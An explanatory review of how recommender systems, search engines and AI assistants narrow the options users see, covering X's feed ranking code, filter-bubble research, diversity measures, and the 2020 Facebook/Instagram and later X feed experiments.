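# How personalization and recommender systems narrow the options users see

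## How feeds, shops, search engines and assistants decide what a user sees

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user, usually by predicting what the user will click, watch or buy. Social media feeds, video and music services and most large online shops use them. A search engine ranks existing web pages against a query, while an AI assistant writes an answer that may name a few products, films or places. In each case, the user sees a small part of what exists, and the design of the system affects which part. Choice architecture is the general term for how a setting selects, orders and presents options, which affects what people choose. Personalization means showing different users different items based on data about them.

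The worry that personalization leaves people with less to choose from took its current form in 2011, when the activist Eli Pariser published a book about what he called the filter bubble. Research since then has not settled the matter. *Filter bubbles*, an encyclopedia entry by Miotto, Wan and Votta (2025), describes a theory that has a large public following but is complicated by the evidence. Researchers disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because they measure different things, at different points between the catalogue and the user's final choice.

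### From a catalogue to a ranked list

A large platform has too many items to examine each one closely on every visit, so it narrows the catalogue in steps. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on recommender design, describes the usual three: candidate generation picks a small subset from billions of items, ranking scores that subset with a more sophisticated model, and re-ranking adjusts the order for business aims such as diversity, fairness and revenue. According to *TGR* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, the industry has built its systems on a sequence like this for a decade, often with an extra "pre-ranking" step in the middle.

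X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so the public can see in unusual detail how its recommender system works. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines, starting from the finished timeline and tracing each decision back to what produced it. X (2026) has since released a newer version that relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The two versions differ in many parts but follow broadly the same sequence of steps.

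When a user opens the "For You" feed, the 2025 code gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from about 35 other sources that look for posts by accounts the user doesn't follow, for instance by comparing the user's interests with those of other users. The code then discards duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old. These steps exclude nearly everything on the platform before the ranking model scores any posts.

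How the system looks for candidates matters because a ranking model can't promote an item that the first step failed to fetch. In a common method, software turns every item into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. It turns the user's history into a vector in the same space, then fetches the items nearest to that point. The 2026 code from X finds posts by strangers this way. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), from TikTok, describes a weakness of the method. Someone who watches both cookery and motor racing has two regions of interest but only one point, which can land between them and serve neither well. Giving each user several points helps, although engineers have to fix the number in advance. The TikTok team was presenting a replacement for the method, so it had a reason to emphasize the flaw.

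Next comes prediction. For each surviving candidate the ranking model at X estimates 15 probabilities, one for each possible reaction. In the 2026 version these include liking, replying, reposting and lingering on the post, and also blocking or muting its author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of reaction × predicted probability of reaction)

X gives positive weights to reactions it treats as good and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. The weights can matter as much as the predictions. According to an analysis of the 2023 code cited by Bekavac and Mayer, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, and a 3% chance of liking post B and a 1% chance of replying to it. Counting only these two reactions, A scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.127, and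 B scores 0.03 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.30. B ranks higher although the user is less than a third as likely to like it. Nobody outside the company can do this calculation for the 2025 feed, because the release sets all 30 ranking weights to a default of zero and omits the values X actually uses. The missing values are part of one of 13 gaps Bekavac and Mayer found where running code depends on something X did not publish.

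The default settings in the 2025 code then multiply a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a reply from an unfollowed account keeps 0.5625 of its score. In the 2026 version, the model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so sorting by score alone could fill the screen with posts from one prolific author. X therefore lowers scores when an author appears repeatedly, but this does not stop the feed from showing ten authors who make the same point. *TGR* argues more generally that item-by-item scoring misses how the items in a list relate to each other, although users experience the list as a whole.

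Finally, the system shows the list and records what happens. In the 2025 code, X mixes the ranked posts with advertisements, account suggestions and other modules, about twenty in all. The user's likes, replies and other reactions then join the history the system uses to predict the next list. Only items that appear can gather clicks, so the system collects more data about the items it already favours. This is one cause of popularity bias, in which a system gives already popular items more exposure than their fit to users warrants.

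Some companies are now combining these steps. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports that a single model replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a pre-ranker and a final ranker on one large recommendation surface at Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service. Tencent has been moving in the same direction, and one of its models composes the whole list at once and is trained partly for diversity. Such designs may lose less along the way, but they also leave fewer intermediate lists that an auditor could use to find the step at which an item disappeared.

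### Where search engines and assistants differ

A feed infers what to show when the user opens it, without needing a request. A search engine starts from a query, and the wording determines much of what it selects. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares these two systems with a shop shelf and an AI assistant. A retailer stocks a shelf from a known catalogue, and suppliers can pay for placement. A search engine ranks existing pages using signals of relevance and, for paid positions, bids. A recommender selects from a platform's inventory. For all three, someone with the right access could list every candidate and check which ones were left out.

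A language model answering from its training produces brand names from statistical patterns in the text it learned from, rather than from a list picked by a category manager. Malthouse and colleagues use the term "generated set" for the short list of options an assistant names in answer to a request. The options and their order can change when the same person repeats the same question, so a product missing from one answer may appear in the next. To find out what an assistant tends to leave out, a researcher has to ask many times and compare the answers with a list of relevant products from another source, because a list compiled only from the assistant's answers would omit the products it never names.

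These tests ran with web search switched off. Many assistants now search the web or a shop's catalogue before they answer, so options are selected twice, first when the search returns some pages and again when the model picks a few names from them. Users can also make requests that few menus can handle, such as a detergent for sensitive skin or a laptop for graphic design, and give reasons and limits in ordinary language. Experiments could test whether such requests bring in suitable products that a standard list would have missed.

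### Five stages at which options drop out

Options narrow in stages, from those that exist to those the user could reach, those the system shows, those the user considers and the one the user chooses. In a hypothetical example, a shopper wants a waterproof jacket, and 500 suitable ones exist. A shop stocks 200 of them, and the shopper could find any of those by searching, filtering or scrolling far enough. The first screen shows 24. The shopper opens four, compares them and buys one.

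Stock accounts for the drop from 500 to 200. The ranking causes most of the drop from 200 to 24, though the shopper's search words contribute. The shopper then narrows the 24 to four, influenced by order, pictures and prices. A study that measures only the first screen would miss a change in what the shopper opens, and one that measures only sales would not show which earlier stage caused a shift. Exposure, meaning what the system shows, is the easiest of the five stages for an outsider to observe, which may be why so much research does not measure the later stages.

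The gap between what a user could reach and what the system shows deserves some care. A jacket on page nine is available in a formal sense, but few people will go that far. The effective option set is a more practical notion: the suitable options a user could find and choose with ordinary effort, given how the system presents them. (Reachability, in the technical sense, concerns whether a user can get a given item recommended by changing his or her own inputs.)

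Marketing researchers drew up a similar scheme long before recommender systems became common. In *Consideration Set Influences on Consumer Decision-Making and Choice*, Shocker, Ben-Akiva and colleagues (1991) described nested sets: all the products anyone could buy, those a given consumer knows of, those that come to mind for a particular purpose (the consideration set), and those still being considered just before the decision. In the studies they reviewed, the average consideration set held between two and eight options depending on the product, and mostly between three and six. They also cite a 1978 analysis by the marketing scholar John Hauser, who argued that membership of the consideration set accounted for 78% of the explainable uncertainty in people's choices, and preferences among the options considered for only 22%. The analysis rests on one old data set, and nobody can observe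 a consideration set directly, but it suggests that getting onto the short list can matter more than being a little better than the others on it.

In those older models, consumers form the short list themselves, weighing the benefit of looking at one more option against the effort. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) points out that digital platforms can also shape the list through ranking, filters, paid placement and preference for their own products. An assistant that names two or three products can supply the whole short list. If the user also lets the assistant make the purchase, the user no longer compares products at all.

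### The filter bubble and its three meanings

The thesis of Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* set off most of this research. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, Pariser described personalization software as "prediction engines" that keep refining a theory of who each person is and what they will want next. Together, he argued, these engines give everyone a separate universe of information. He granted that people had always picked media to suit their interests, but said that three things were new. Each user is alone in the bubble, whereas even a golf channel has an audience that shares a frame of reference. The bubble is invisible, since Google does not tell users what it has inferred about them. And users do not choose to enter it the way they choose a partisan newspaper.

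These claims are about personalization in general, and Pariser attached several fears to them, including fewer chance discoveries, stronger confirmation bias and more attention-grabbing news. Researchers testing the thesis had to decide what to measure. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, a 2026 review by Albert, Leysen and colleagues, examined how they did so. The reviewers found 116 relevant papers published between 2011 and 2024, analyzed 40 of them in depth and identified three recurring types of study.

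Researchers study the *algorithmic exposure bubble* by looking at the system's output. One team, for example, compared the topics and political leanings of the articles that two news websites recommended, and compared personalized recommendations with a ranking by popularity. These comparisons do not take into account whether anyone read the articles.

Studies of the *user-behavior-narrowing bubble* concern what people click, watch or buy. In the review's example, researchers ran a simulation in which they varied the recommendation strategy and measured the diversity of what the simulated users consumed. A feed could offer plenty of variety and still score low on this measure if users kept picking the same kind of item.

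Researchers studying the *preference-reinforcement bubble* look for tastes or opinions that harden or shift over repeated rounds of recommendation. This type comes closest to Pariser's fear that people would indoctrinate themselves, and it is the hardest to study with real users because platforms cannot log preferences. It overlaps with the idea of an echo chamber, but Albert and colleagues attribute echo chambers mainly to people's own preference for agreeable content and company, and preference-reinforcement bubbles mainly to the recommender.

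The reviewers picked the 40 papers to cover as many approaches as possible, not to be a representative sample, so the review cannot show how common each type is. It does help explain why results have seemed to conflict. One team may find that a platform's recommendations are narrow, while another may find that its users' opinions have not changed, and both can be right.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, had already proposed dropping the term. They suggested studying a loop between what users engage with, what the system shows them and what they think. If people click mostly on one kind of item, the system shows them more of it, which may change what they think and therefore what they click next. The algorithm sets only the link from engagement to exposure, while the other two depend on human psychology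 and much else in a person's life. They thought each link probably exists in some form, with effects that are often small and vary with context, but they knew of no study that had measured all three consistently with real users. They also noted that the loop need not continue indefinitely, because people have limited time and other sources of information, and some systems deliberately mix in variety.

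In their framework, narrow exposure matters only if it changes what people think. That is a reasonable test for political beliefs, but it fits shopping less well. A buyer who never sees the cheaper of two equally good jackets has lost something even if their tastes stay the same.

### Narrower than what?

Any system that shows a finite list leaves things out. A purely chronological feed favours people who post often or posted recently, and alphabetical order favours firms whose names start with A. Shop windows, front pages and friends' advice are selective too, so the fact that a recommender hides most of the catalogue is not in itself evidence of harm. Researchers can test whether a recommender shows less variety than a stated alternative, called the baseline, would have shown the same people.

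Whether a recommender seems to narrow what users see can depend on the baseline it is compared with. The "For You" feed on X includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so it may well show more unfamiliar authors than a chronological list of posts from followed accounts. It could still cover fewer topics, if those unfamiliar authors all write about the user's favourite subject. The result might differ again if the baseline were a ranking of the most popular posts. The baselines in the studies that Albert and colleagues reviewed included chronological and popularity rankings and, in one browser experiment, a new tab that opened on a blank page instead of on recommendations. Another possible baseline is a recommender that does not rely on profiling the user, since the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one such version.

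An obvious baseline for AI assistants is the same task done without AI, but it is not very informative to find that a chatbot naming two products offers fewer than a results page listing forty. The model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* avoids this problem by giving the shopper two products to compare both with and without AI, so any difference comes from which products they are.

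A baseline also has to separate the system's influence from the user's. If heavy users of a music service listen to fewer genres than light users, the service may have narrowed their listening, or people with settled tastes may simply use it more. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which covers 144 articles, distinguishes observational studies from controlled ones. Observational studies analyze behaviour under the existing system, often on a large scale, but have trouble establishing causes. Controlled studies give one group a different recommender from another, ideally by random assignment, so a difference between the groups is much stronger evidence of the system's effect. Random assignment is less reliable on social platforms, because people in the comparison group still see what their friends in the other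 group share. Using a person's own past as the baseline avoids some of these difficulties, but tastes also change with age, season and fashion.

### Counting variety, for one user and for everyone

Once there is a baseline, a claim of narrowing still needs a number. The simplest is a count of distinct items or categories, but a count treats a genre that fills half the screen the same as one that appears once. Entropy takes the shares into account. If category *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of what a user sees, then

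H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

with categories that have no share contributing zero. H is hard to picture, so it is common to convert it into the effective number, N = 2^H. This is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. Four genres with a quarter of the screen each give H = 2 and N = 4. Four genres with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 give H = 1.75 and N ≈ 3.4: there are still four genres, but the user gets a little less variety than that suggests.

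The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, measures how unequally a system spreads exposure over items. Sort the *n* items from least to most exposed, and let *x*ᵢ be the exposure of the item in position *i*. Then

G = (2 Σ *i* *x*ᵢ) / (*n* Σ *x*ᵢ) − (*n* + 1)/*n*

The index is 0 when every item gets the same exposure. It approaches 1 when the catalogue is large and a few items get almost all the exposure.

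Both measures depend on whose exposure is counted. Individual diversity is the variety that one user sees or consumes. Aggregate diversity is how evenly exposure or consumption is spread across items for all users combined. Pappalardo and colleagues distinguish these levels and add a third, the variety of people who consume a given item. Diversity can increase at one level while it decreases at another.

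Suppose a music service has eight genres and four users, who all listen for the same amount of time. At first everyone gets the same four genres in equal shares, so each user's effective number is 4. Since the lists are identical, the effective number for the whole audience is also 4. Four genres get no exposure and the other four get a quarter each, so Σ *i* *x*ᵢ = (5 + 6 + 7 + 8)/4 = 6.5 and G = 13/8 − 9/8 = 0.5.

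The service then personalizes, giving each user equal shares of two genres that nobody else gets. Each user's entropy falls to 1 and the effective number to 2. Across the audience, each of the eight genres has a one-eighth share, so entropy is 3, the effective number is 8 and the Gini index is 0. Variety has halved for each user but doubled for the audience. The last row of the table shows a different outcome, in which the service gives all four users the same two genres.

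| What the four users get | Effective number for each user | Effective number for the audience | Gini index for the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same four genres | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Two genres each, none shared | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| The same two genres | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |

An individual measure gives the same result for the second and third rows, but the two are opposites for musicians, because every genre has listeners in the second row and six of the eight have none in the third. The second row also matches Pariser's description of users who are each alone in a bubble, yet it has the best aggregate figures in the table. A platform may therefore accurately report that aggregate diversity is rising while each of its users hears less variety.

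These figures depend on how the researcher defines the categories and which items they include, so readers should check both in any study. Splitting "rock" into twelve subgenres will raise the effective number without adding a song. The Gini index in the first row of the table is 0.5 because the four absent genres count as zeros. If the researcher had listed only the genres that someone heard, the same listening data would have given 0. The formulas also ignore suitability, so eight steakhouses in equal shares have an effective number of 8 even for a vegetarian who could eat at none of them.

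## Facebook and Instagram: the 2020 election experiments

A Facebook user may never read news from the other political side because their friends do not post any, because the ranking places it too low, or because they scroll past it. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), tried to measure how much each cause contributes. Facebook employed and funded all three authors. They studied 10.1 million US users who stated a political affiliation on their profiles, and the links those users shared between July 2014 and January 2015.

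The analysis covered about 226,000 links to "hard" news, such as national politics and world affairs. Each link's score was the average political affiliation of the people who shared it, and a link counted as cross-cutting if it leaned away from the viewer's side. The data included 3.8 billion cases in which a friend had shared one of these links, 903 million in which one appeared on the user's screen, and 59 million clicks.

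| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share if users got links from random people | about 45% | about 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of what friends posted | 24% | 35% |
| Reduction due to ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Further reduction due to clicks | 6% | 17% |

The last two rows show how much less likely a cross-cutting link was to appear on screen than a congenial one, and how much less likely it was to be clicked once it appeared. (A summary that *Science* printed with the paper gives 15% and 70%, which do not match the paper's text.) The authors concluded that individual choices limit exposure to opposing views more than algorithms do. The table supports this for conservatives. For liberals, ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking, so the conclusion holds for them only if their choice of friends counts as an individual choice.

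Critics objected to that step. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing recalled that the paper drew criticism partly because it ignored Facebook's friend recommendations and how an interface shapes what people do. Because Facebook suggests friends, its software also affects the first stage. The later stages are hard to separate too. The ranking used which sites a user had clicked on before, and people click less on links further down the feed, although the analysis adjusted for position. The sample included only people willing to state their politics on a profile. Since everyone had the ranked feed, the study could not show what the same people would have seen with a different one.

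### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

In 2020 Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run several experiments with university researchers during the US presidential election. Users consented to take part, and the researchers registered their analysis plans in advance. Meta did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the papers, and it could not block publication.

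*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) first describes the feeds of US adults on Facebook in the summer of 2020. A Facebook classifier estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each page or group got the average score of its audience. Friends, pages and groups on the user's side of the scale were classed as like-minded sources, and everything they posted counted as like-minded content, even a holiday photo.

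The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones, with the rest from sources near the middle. For 20.6% of users, like-minded sources supplied more than three-quarters of what they saw. News made up only 6.7% of the median user's feed. Most users were not confined to like-minded sources, but they saw little from opposing ones.

The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and the analysis covered 23,377 users. For a random half of them, the team moved all content from like-minded sources as far down the ranking as it could without leaving some feeds almost empty. Like-minded sources supplied an average of 36.2% of the posts this group viewed, against 53.7% in the control group, or about 92 of 255 posts on a typical day against 143 of 267. Sources in the middle filled more of the freed space (35.9% of posts, against 25.6%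 in the control group) than cross-cutting sources did (27.9%, against 20.7%).

Based on those average shares, the effective number of source types was 2.74 for the control group and 2.98 for the treated group, where 3 would be a perfectly even split. By this measure, the intervention removed most of the imbalance between the three types. Individual feeds were less balanced than the averages, so most users had lower figures.

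Users partly resisted the change. The treated group clicked on, liked and shared less like-minded content in total because they saw less of it, but they were more likely than the control group to react to each like-minded post they saw and less likely to react to each cross-cutting post. The time they spent on Facebook did not change significantly.

Surveys after the election, while the intervention was still running, measured eight political outcomes, including ideological extremity, beliefs about election misconduct and affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other). None of the eight changed significantly. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary), and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. They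 also made 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with strong views or people whose feeds had been especially one-sided, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

### A chronological feed, and a feed without reshares

Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led an experiment in which some users kept the normal ranked feed and others saw the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part over three months, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an article from Princeton SPIA, Guess's own school.

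The figures below come from the project's own announcement, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). The changes are relative, so a 68.8% increase on a 2.6% share of the feed brings it to about 4.4%.

| Type of content | Average share, Facebook | Change with chronological feed | Average share, Instagram | Change with chronological feed |
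|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

People with the chronological feed also spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they spent about a fifth less time per day than people with the ranked feed (37% more than the average US monthly user, compared with 73% more). If both groups scrolled at the same speed, Facebook users with the chronological feed would have seen slightly fewer political posts in total, even though those posts made up a larger share of their feed.

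Whether the ranked feed was narrower than the chronological one depends on which posts are counted. Guess told the podcast host Matt Grossmann, in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (2023), that the chronological feed had a smaller share of posts from like-minded sources and a larger share from moderate or mixed ones. Across all posts, ranking therefore favoured the user's own side. But Messing points to the paper's supplementary results, in which ranking reduced exposure to *political* content from like-minded sources. The two findings are compatible because most posts are not about politics. Ranking apparently showed people more from like-minded friends but less of those friends' political content.

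The chronological feed did not significantly change how polarized people were on issues, how they felt about the parties or how much they knew about politics.

A related experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users did find an effect on what people knew. The team removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics. Those users became worse at recognizing recent news events, but their polarization did not change significantly. Guess's explanation was that removing reshares took away some unreliable material but even more news from trustworthy sources.

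### From available to seen to engaged with

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, followed the approach of the 2015 study with far more data, using aggregated records for 208 million US users during the election period. They compared three audiences for political news links: people who could have seen a link because a friend, page or group had posted it, people who saw it, and people who engaged with it. They did not change anyone's feed or measure attitudes.

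The paper used a segregation index, which takes the average share of conservatives in the audiences of what conservatives see and subtracts the same average for what liberals see. The index is 0 if both sides see the same things and 1 if they see nothing in common. The paper reported that segregation was high, and that it increased from potential audiences to actual ones and again to engaged ones. Far more links had an almost exclusively conservative audience than an almost exclusively liberal one. Among links posted at least 100 times that Meta's fact-checking partners rated false, 97% reached more conservatives than liberals, although such links were a very small part of political news.

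In a 2023 letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, Messing, who had left Facebook in January 2020, disputed this account of ranking's role. The increase from potential to actual audiences appeared when the researchers grouped links by website. He argued that there was no meaningful difference before and after ranking when they treated each link separately.

A hypothetical example shows how grouping links by website can produce such a result. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives can each see two links, one to a news site that only their own side reads and one to a video site that both sides use. All the liberals get one video, and all the conservatives get another. By website, the audiences for the conservatives' links are on average 75% conservative (100% for their news site and 50% for the video site). The figure for the liberals' links is 25%, so the index is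 0.5. By individual link, the index is 1, since no link reaches both sides. If the ranking hides the videos, the index by website rises to 1, while the index by link stays at 1. Measured by website, the feed becomes more segregated, even though the two sides never had a link in common. Messing suggested that something like this may have happened if Facebook's ranking gave lower scores to links from mixed sites such as YouTube.

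González-Bailón and Lazer replied in the same issue that the overall average hides opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation for links posted by users and pages, and reduced it sharply for links posted in groups. They added that audience clustering at the political extremes, a separate measure, rose after ranking whether they counted links or websites.

Messing's argument about the overall figure is stronger, because the original paper warned that grouping by website understates segregation. The reply shows why an overall figure near zero does not mean that ranking was neutral. The chronological-feed experiment does not resolve the dispute either, because it compared two ways of ordering posts, whereas the segregation study compared what users saw with everything they could have seen.

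### What unchanged attitudes can show about exposure

The experiments changed users' exposure a great deal but did not measurably change their political attitudes. That null result does not show that Facebook's feeds were broad to begin with. In the control group of the like-minded experiment, the average user got more than half of what they saw from one political side, and that figure does not depend on whether the treatment changed anyone's opinions.

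The results count against a simple version of the filter bubble, in which one-sided feeds polarize people and more balanced feeds quickly reverse it. They are weaker evidence about how feeds affected opinions over many years. Nyhan and colleagues offered several reasons why attitudes did not change. Politics fills little of the feed, Facebook is only one of many sources of information, and opinions are hard to shift during a bitter presidential campaign. For ethical reasons, they also reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and an increase might polarize people more than an equal reduction depolarizes them. Three months is short compared with the years participants had already spent on the platform. Lasting changes in whom users follow may be another explanation, as a later experiment on X suggests.

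Messing cites a review by the researchers Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham, who argued that the experiments were too noisy to detect small effects that might add up over time. The bound of 0.12 standard deviations rules out a large shift within three months, but a much smaller one could still matter if repeated over many years.

### Meta's emergency measures

In 2024, other researchers objected that Meta had altered the control group's ranked feed in the middle of the chronological-feed experiment by making temporary emergency changes to its ranking around the election. Using a different Meta dataset, they found that views of trustworthy news sources rose relative to views of untrustworthy ones from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, a period that covers much of the experiment. The chronological feed may have looked worse on untrustworthy content partly because the ranked feed was showing less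 of it than usual.

*Science* published an editorial on the criticism, and the original authors replied in an online letter. As Courthouse News reported, Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta maintained that it had been forthcoming.

The objection restricts what the experiment shows without making its comparison meaningless. Chance decided who kept the ranked feed, so the difference between the groups is good evidence about the ranking in force during those months. It is weaker evidence about Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month, and it cannot establish that ordinary ranking has no effect on attitudes. The like-minded experiment is less vulnerable, since both of its groups had ranked feeds and the emergency changes presumably reached both. (It had a smaller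 problem of its own, a technical fault that let more like-minded content through on 2 and 3 November.)

Facebook's feed has also changed since 2020. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that the feed's ranking made news less visible. González-Bailón and Lazer noted in their reply that Facebook had begun adding posts picked purely by algorithm. The 2020 figures describe a feed that depended more on the user's own network.

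### How ranking changes what people post

The other objection would apply even if Meta had not changed its ranking. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking by predicted engagement rewards some messages, and that people who post learn what will spread and produce more of it over time, which changes the information available to everyone. He calls this a selection environment and argues that it could do serious harm even if ranked feeds rarely change a viewer's mind in the short term.

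An experiment on individuals cannot detect how ranking changes what people post. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still sees posts by people who learned to write for the ranked one. About 231 million people in the US used Facebook each month in late 2020, so an experiment with 23,000 of them involves roughly one user in 10,000. Politicians and newspapers have no reason to change their posts for so few readers. If ranking had discouraged a certain kind of post, posts of that kind would be missing from both groups' feeds, and comparing the groups would show no difference.

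*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the same point about the chronological-feed experiment. In the paper's own study, Twitter users reported how they felt after reading individual tweets. Tweets selected by the engagement-based algorithm left them with a worse view of the other political side and a better view of their own than tweets from a chronological timeline did. These reactions to single posts may not last, but they suggest which posts the algorithm rewarded, and therefore what people seeking an audience had an incentive to write.

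Guess acknowledged in his interview with Grossmann that the experiments give only "one slice of a very complex picture" because they change one thing and hold everything else constant. Clementson's article is a commentary and does not measure how much the supply of posts has changed or in which direction. A chronological feed would not remove the incentive either, because it rewards people for posting often. Measuring the effect would require changing the ranking for whole communities, so that people who post have a reason to adapt, and then comparing both what they write and what their readers see.

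## X: switching the feed algorithm on and off

Participants in the 2020 chronological-feed experiment already had a ranked feed, so the experiment could only test the effect of removing it. On X, researchers could also test the effect of adding one, because in 2023 users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, and a sizeable minority had chosen the chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments at once, switching the algorithm on for some users and off for others. They worked without X's cooperation, which kept them independent of the company but left them with a smaller sample and mostly self-reported data on which feed people used.

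The survey company YouGov recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 people completed a first survey, and 4,965 completed a second about seven weeks later. Of those 4,965, 3,759 had started on X's default ranked feed and 1,206 on the chronological one. The researchers assigned everyone at random to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

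Some participants, 784 at the start and 599 at the end, also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The extension showed that 89% of these participants were on the feed they were supposed to use.

### What the ranked feed added and removed

The extension captured both feeds from each user, so differences between users cannot explain differences between the feeds. A language model sorted the posts by political leaning and type of account.

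| Type of account | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Other | 4.5% | 4.7% |

News outlets lost more than half their share, with declines for both liberal and conservative outlets. Based on these averages, the effective number of account types fell from about 3.8 to 3.4, making the ranked feed somewhat narrower by this measure. The measure can't show whether users saw more or fewer individual authors.

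The ranked feed also strongly favoured popular posts. Its median post had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. This matters more because users may not much prefer the popular posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an earlier audit of Twitter, found that users only slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm selected and were less likely to prefer the political ones.

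Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked feeds. In a simple partisan filter bubble, ranking would instead remove posts from the other side. The effective number of political sides in Democrats' feeds, which can be at most 2, rose from 1.23 to 1.36, though the feeds were still overwhelmingly liberal. Among Republicans and independents, ranking raised the conservative share from 52.4% to 54.2%.

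For both groups, however, the algorithm promoted political activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other side. A Democrat who switched to the ranked feed would typically have seen a larger share of conservative posts, but also considerably more posts from liberal activists. Whether this counts as narrowing depends on whether one looks at all political posts or only those from activists.

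### What changed when the algorithm went on or off

Gauthier and colleagues compared people according to the feed they were assigned, whether or not they stayed on it. Three of the survey results show the pattern:

| Started on → assigned to | Priority for Republican issues (average, 0–100) | Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
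| Chronological → chronological | 37.8 | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → ranked | 42.5 | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Ranked → ranked | 43.3 | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Ranked → chronological | 44.3 | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved all three measures in a conservative direction. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off had no significant effect on any of the attitudes. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards the two parties.

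The second experiment had three times as many participants as the first, so a small sample alone doesn't explain why it found no effect. Its estimate for the combined index was 0.017 standard deviations towards conservative positions, and the reported P-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching the algorithm off had reversed the 0.12 shift, the experiment should have detected it.

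The researchers attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. They argue that the ranked feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, including those of conservative activists, and that some users then follow those activists. When these users switch the algorithm off, they stop getting its suggestions but still see posts from the accounts it led them to follow, so part of its influence on their feed remains.

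To test the first part of this explanation, the team collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those switched to the ranked feed became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists than those who stayed. The switch did not significantly change how many liberal accounts or news outlets they followed. Among people who had started on the ranked feed, switching it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

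The team then examined what participants saw, or would have seen, in their chronological feeds at the end of the study. Those feeds contain only posts from followed accounts, so they are a good test of whether new follows had changed what was available without the algorithm. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had been switched to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one. No such difference existed before the experiment. The estimate is imprecise (the interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points) because few people ran the extension at the end.

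Switching the algorithm off made posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets more common and posts from liberal activists rarer, but it did not significantly change the conservative share of the feed. A chronological feed can therefore bring back news that ranking had pushed out without undoing the changes in whom people follow.

### Lasting influence, or different people?

The two starting groups were not randomly assigned. Users had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who did were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. They may also have reacted more strongly to a ranked feed than people who kept the default. If so, switching the algorithm off may have had no effect because it had never much influenced the people using it.

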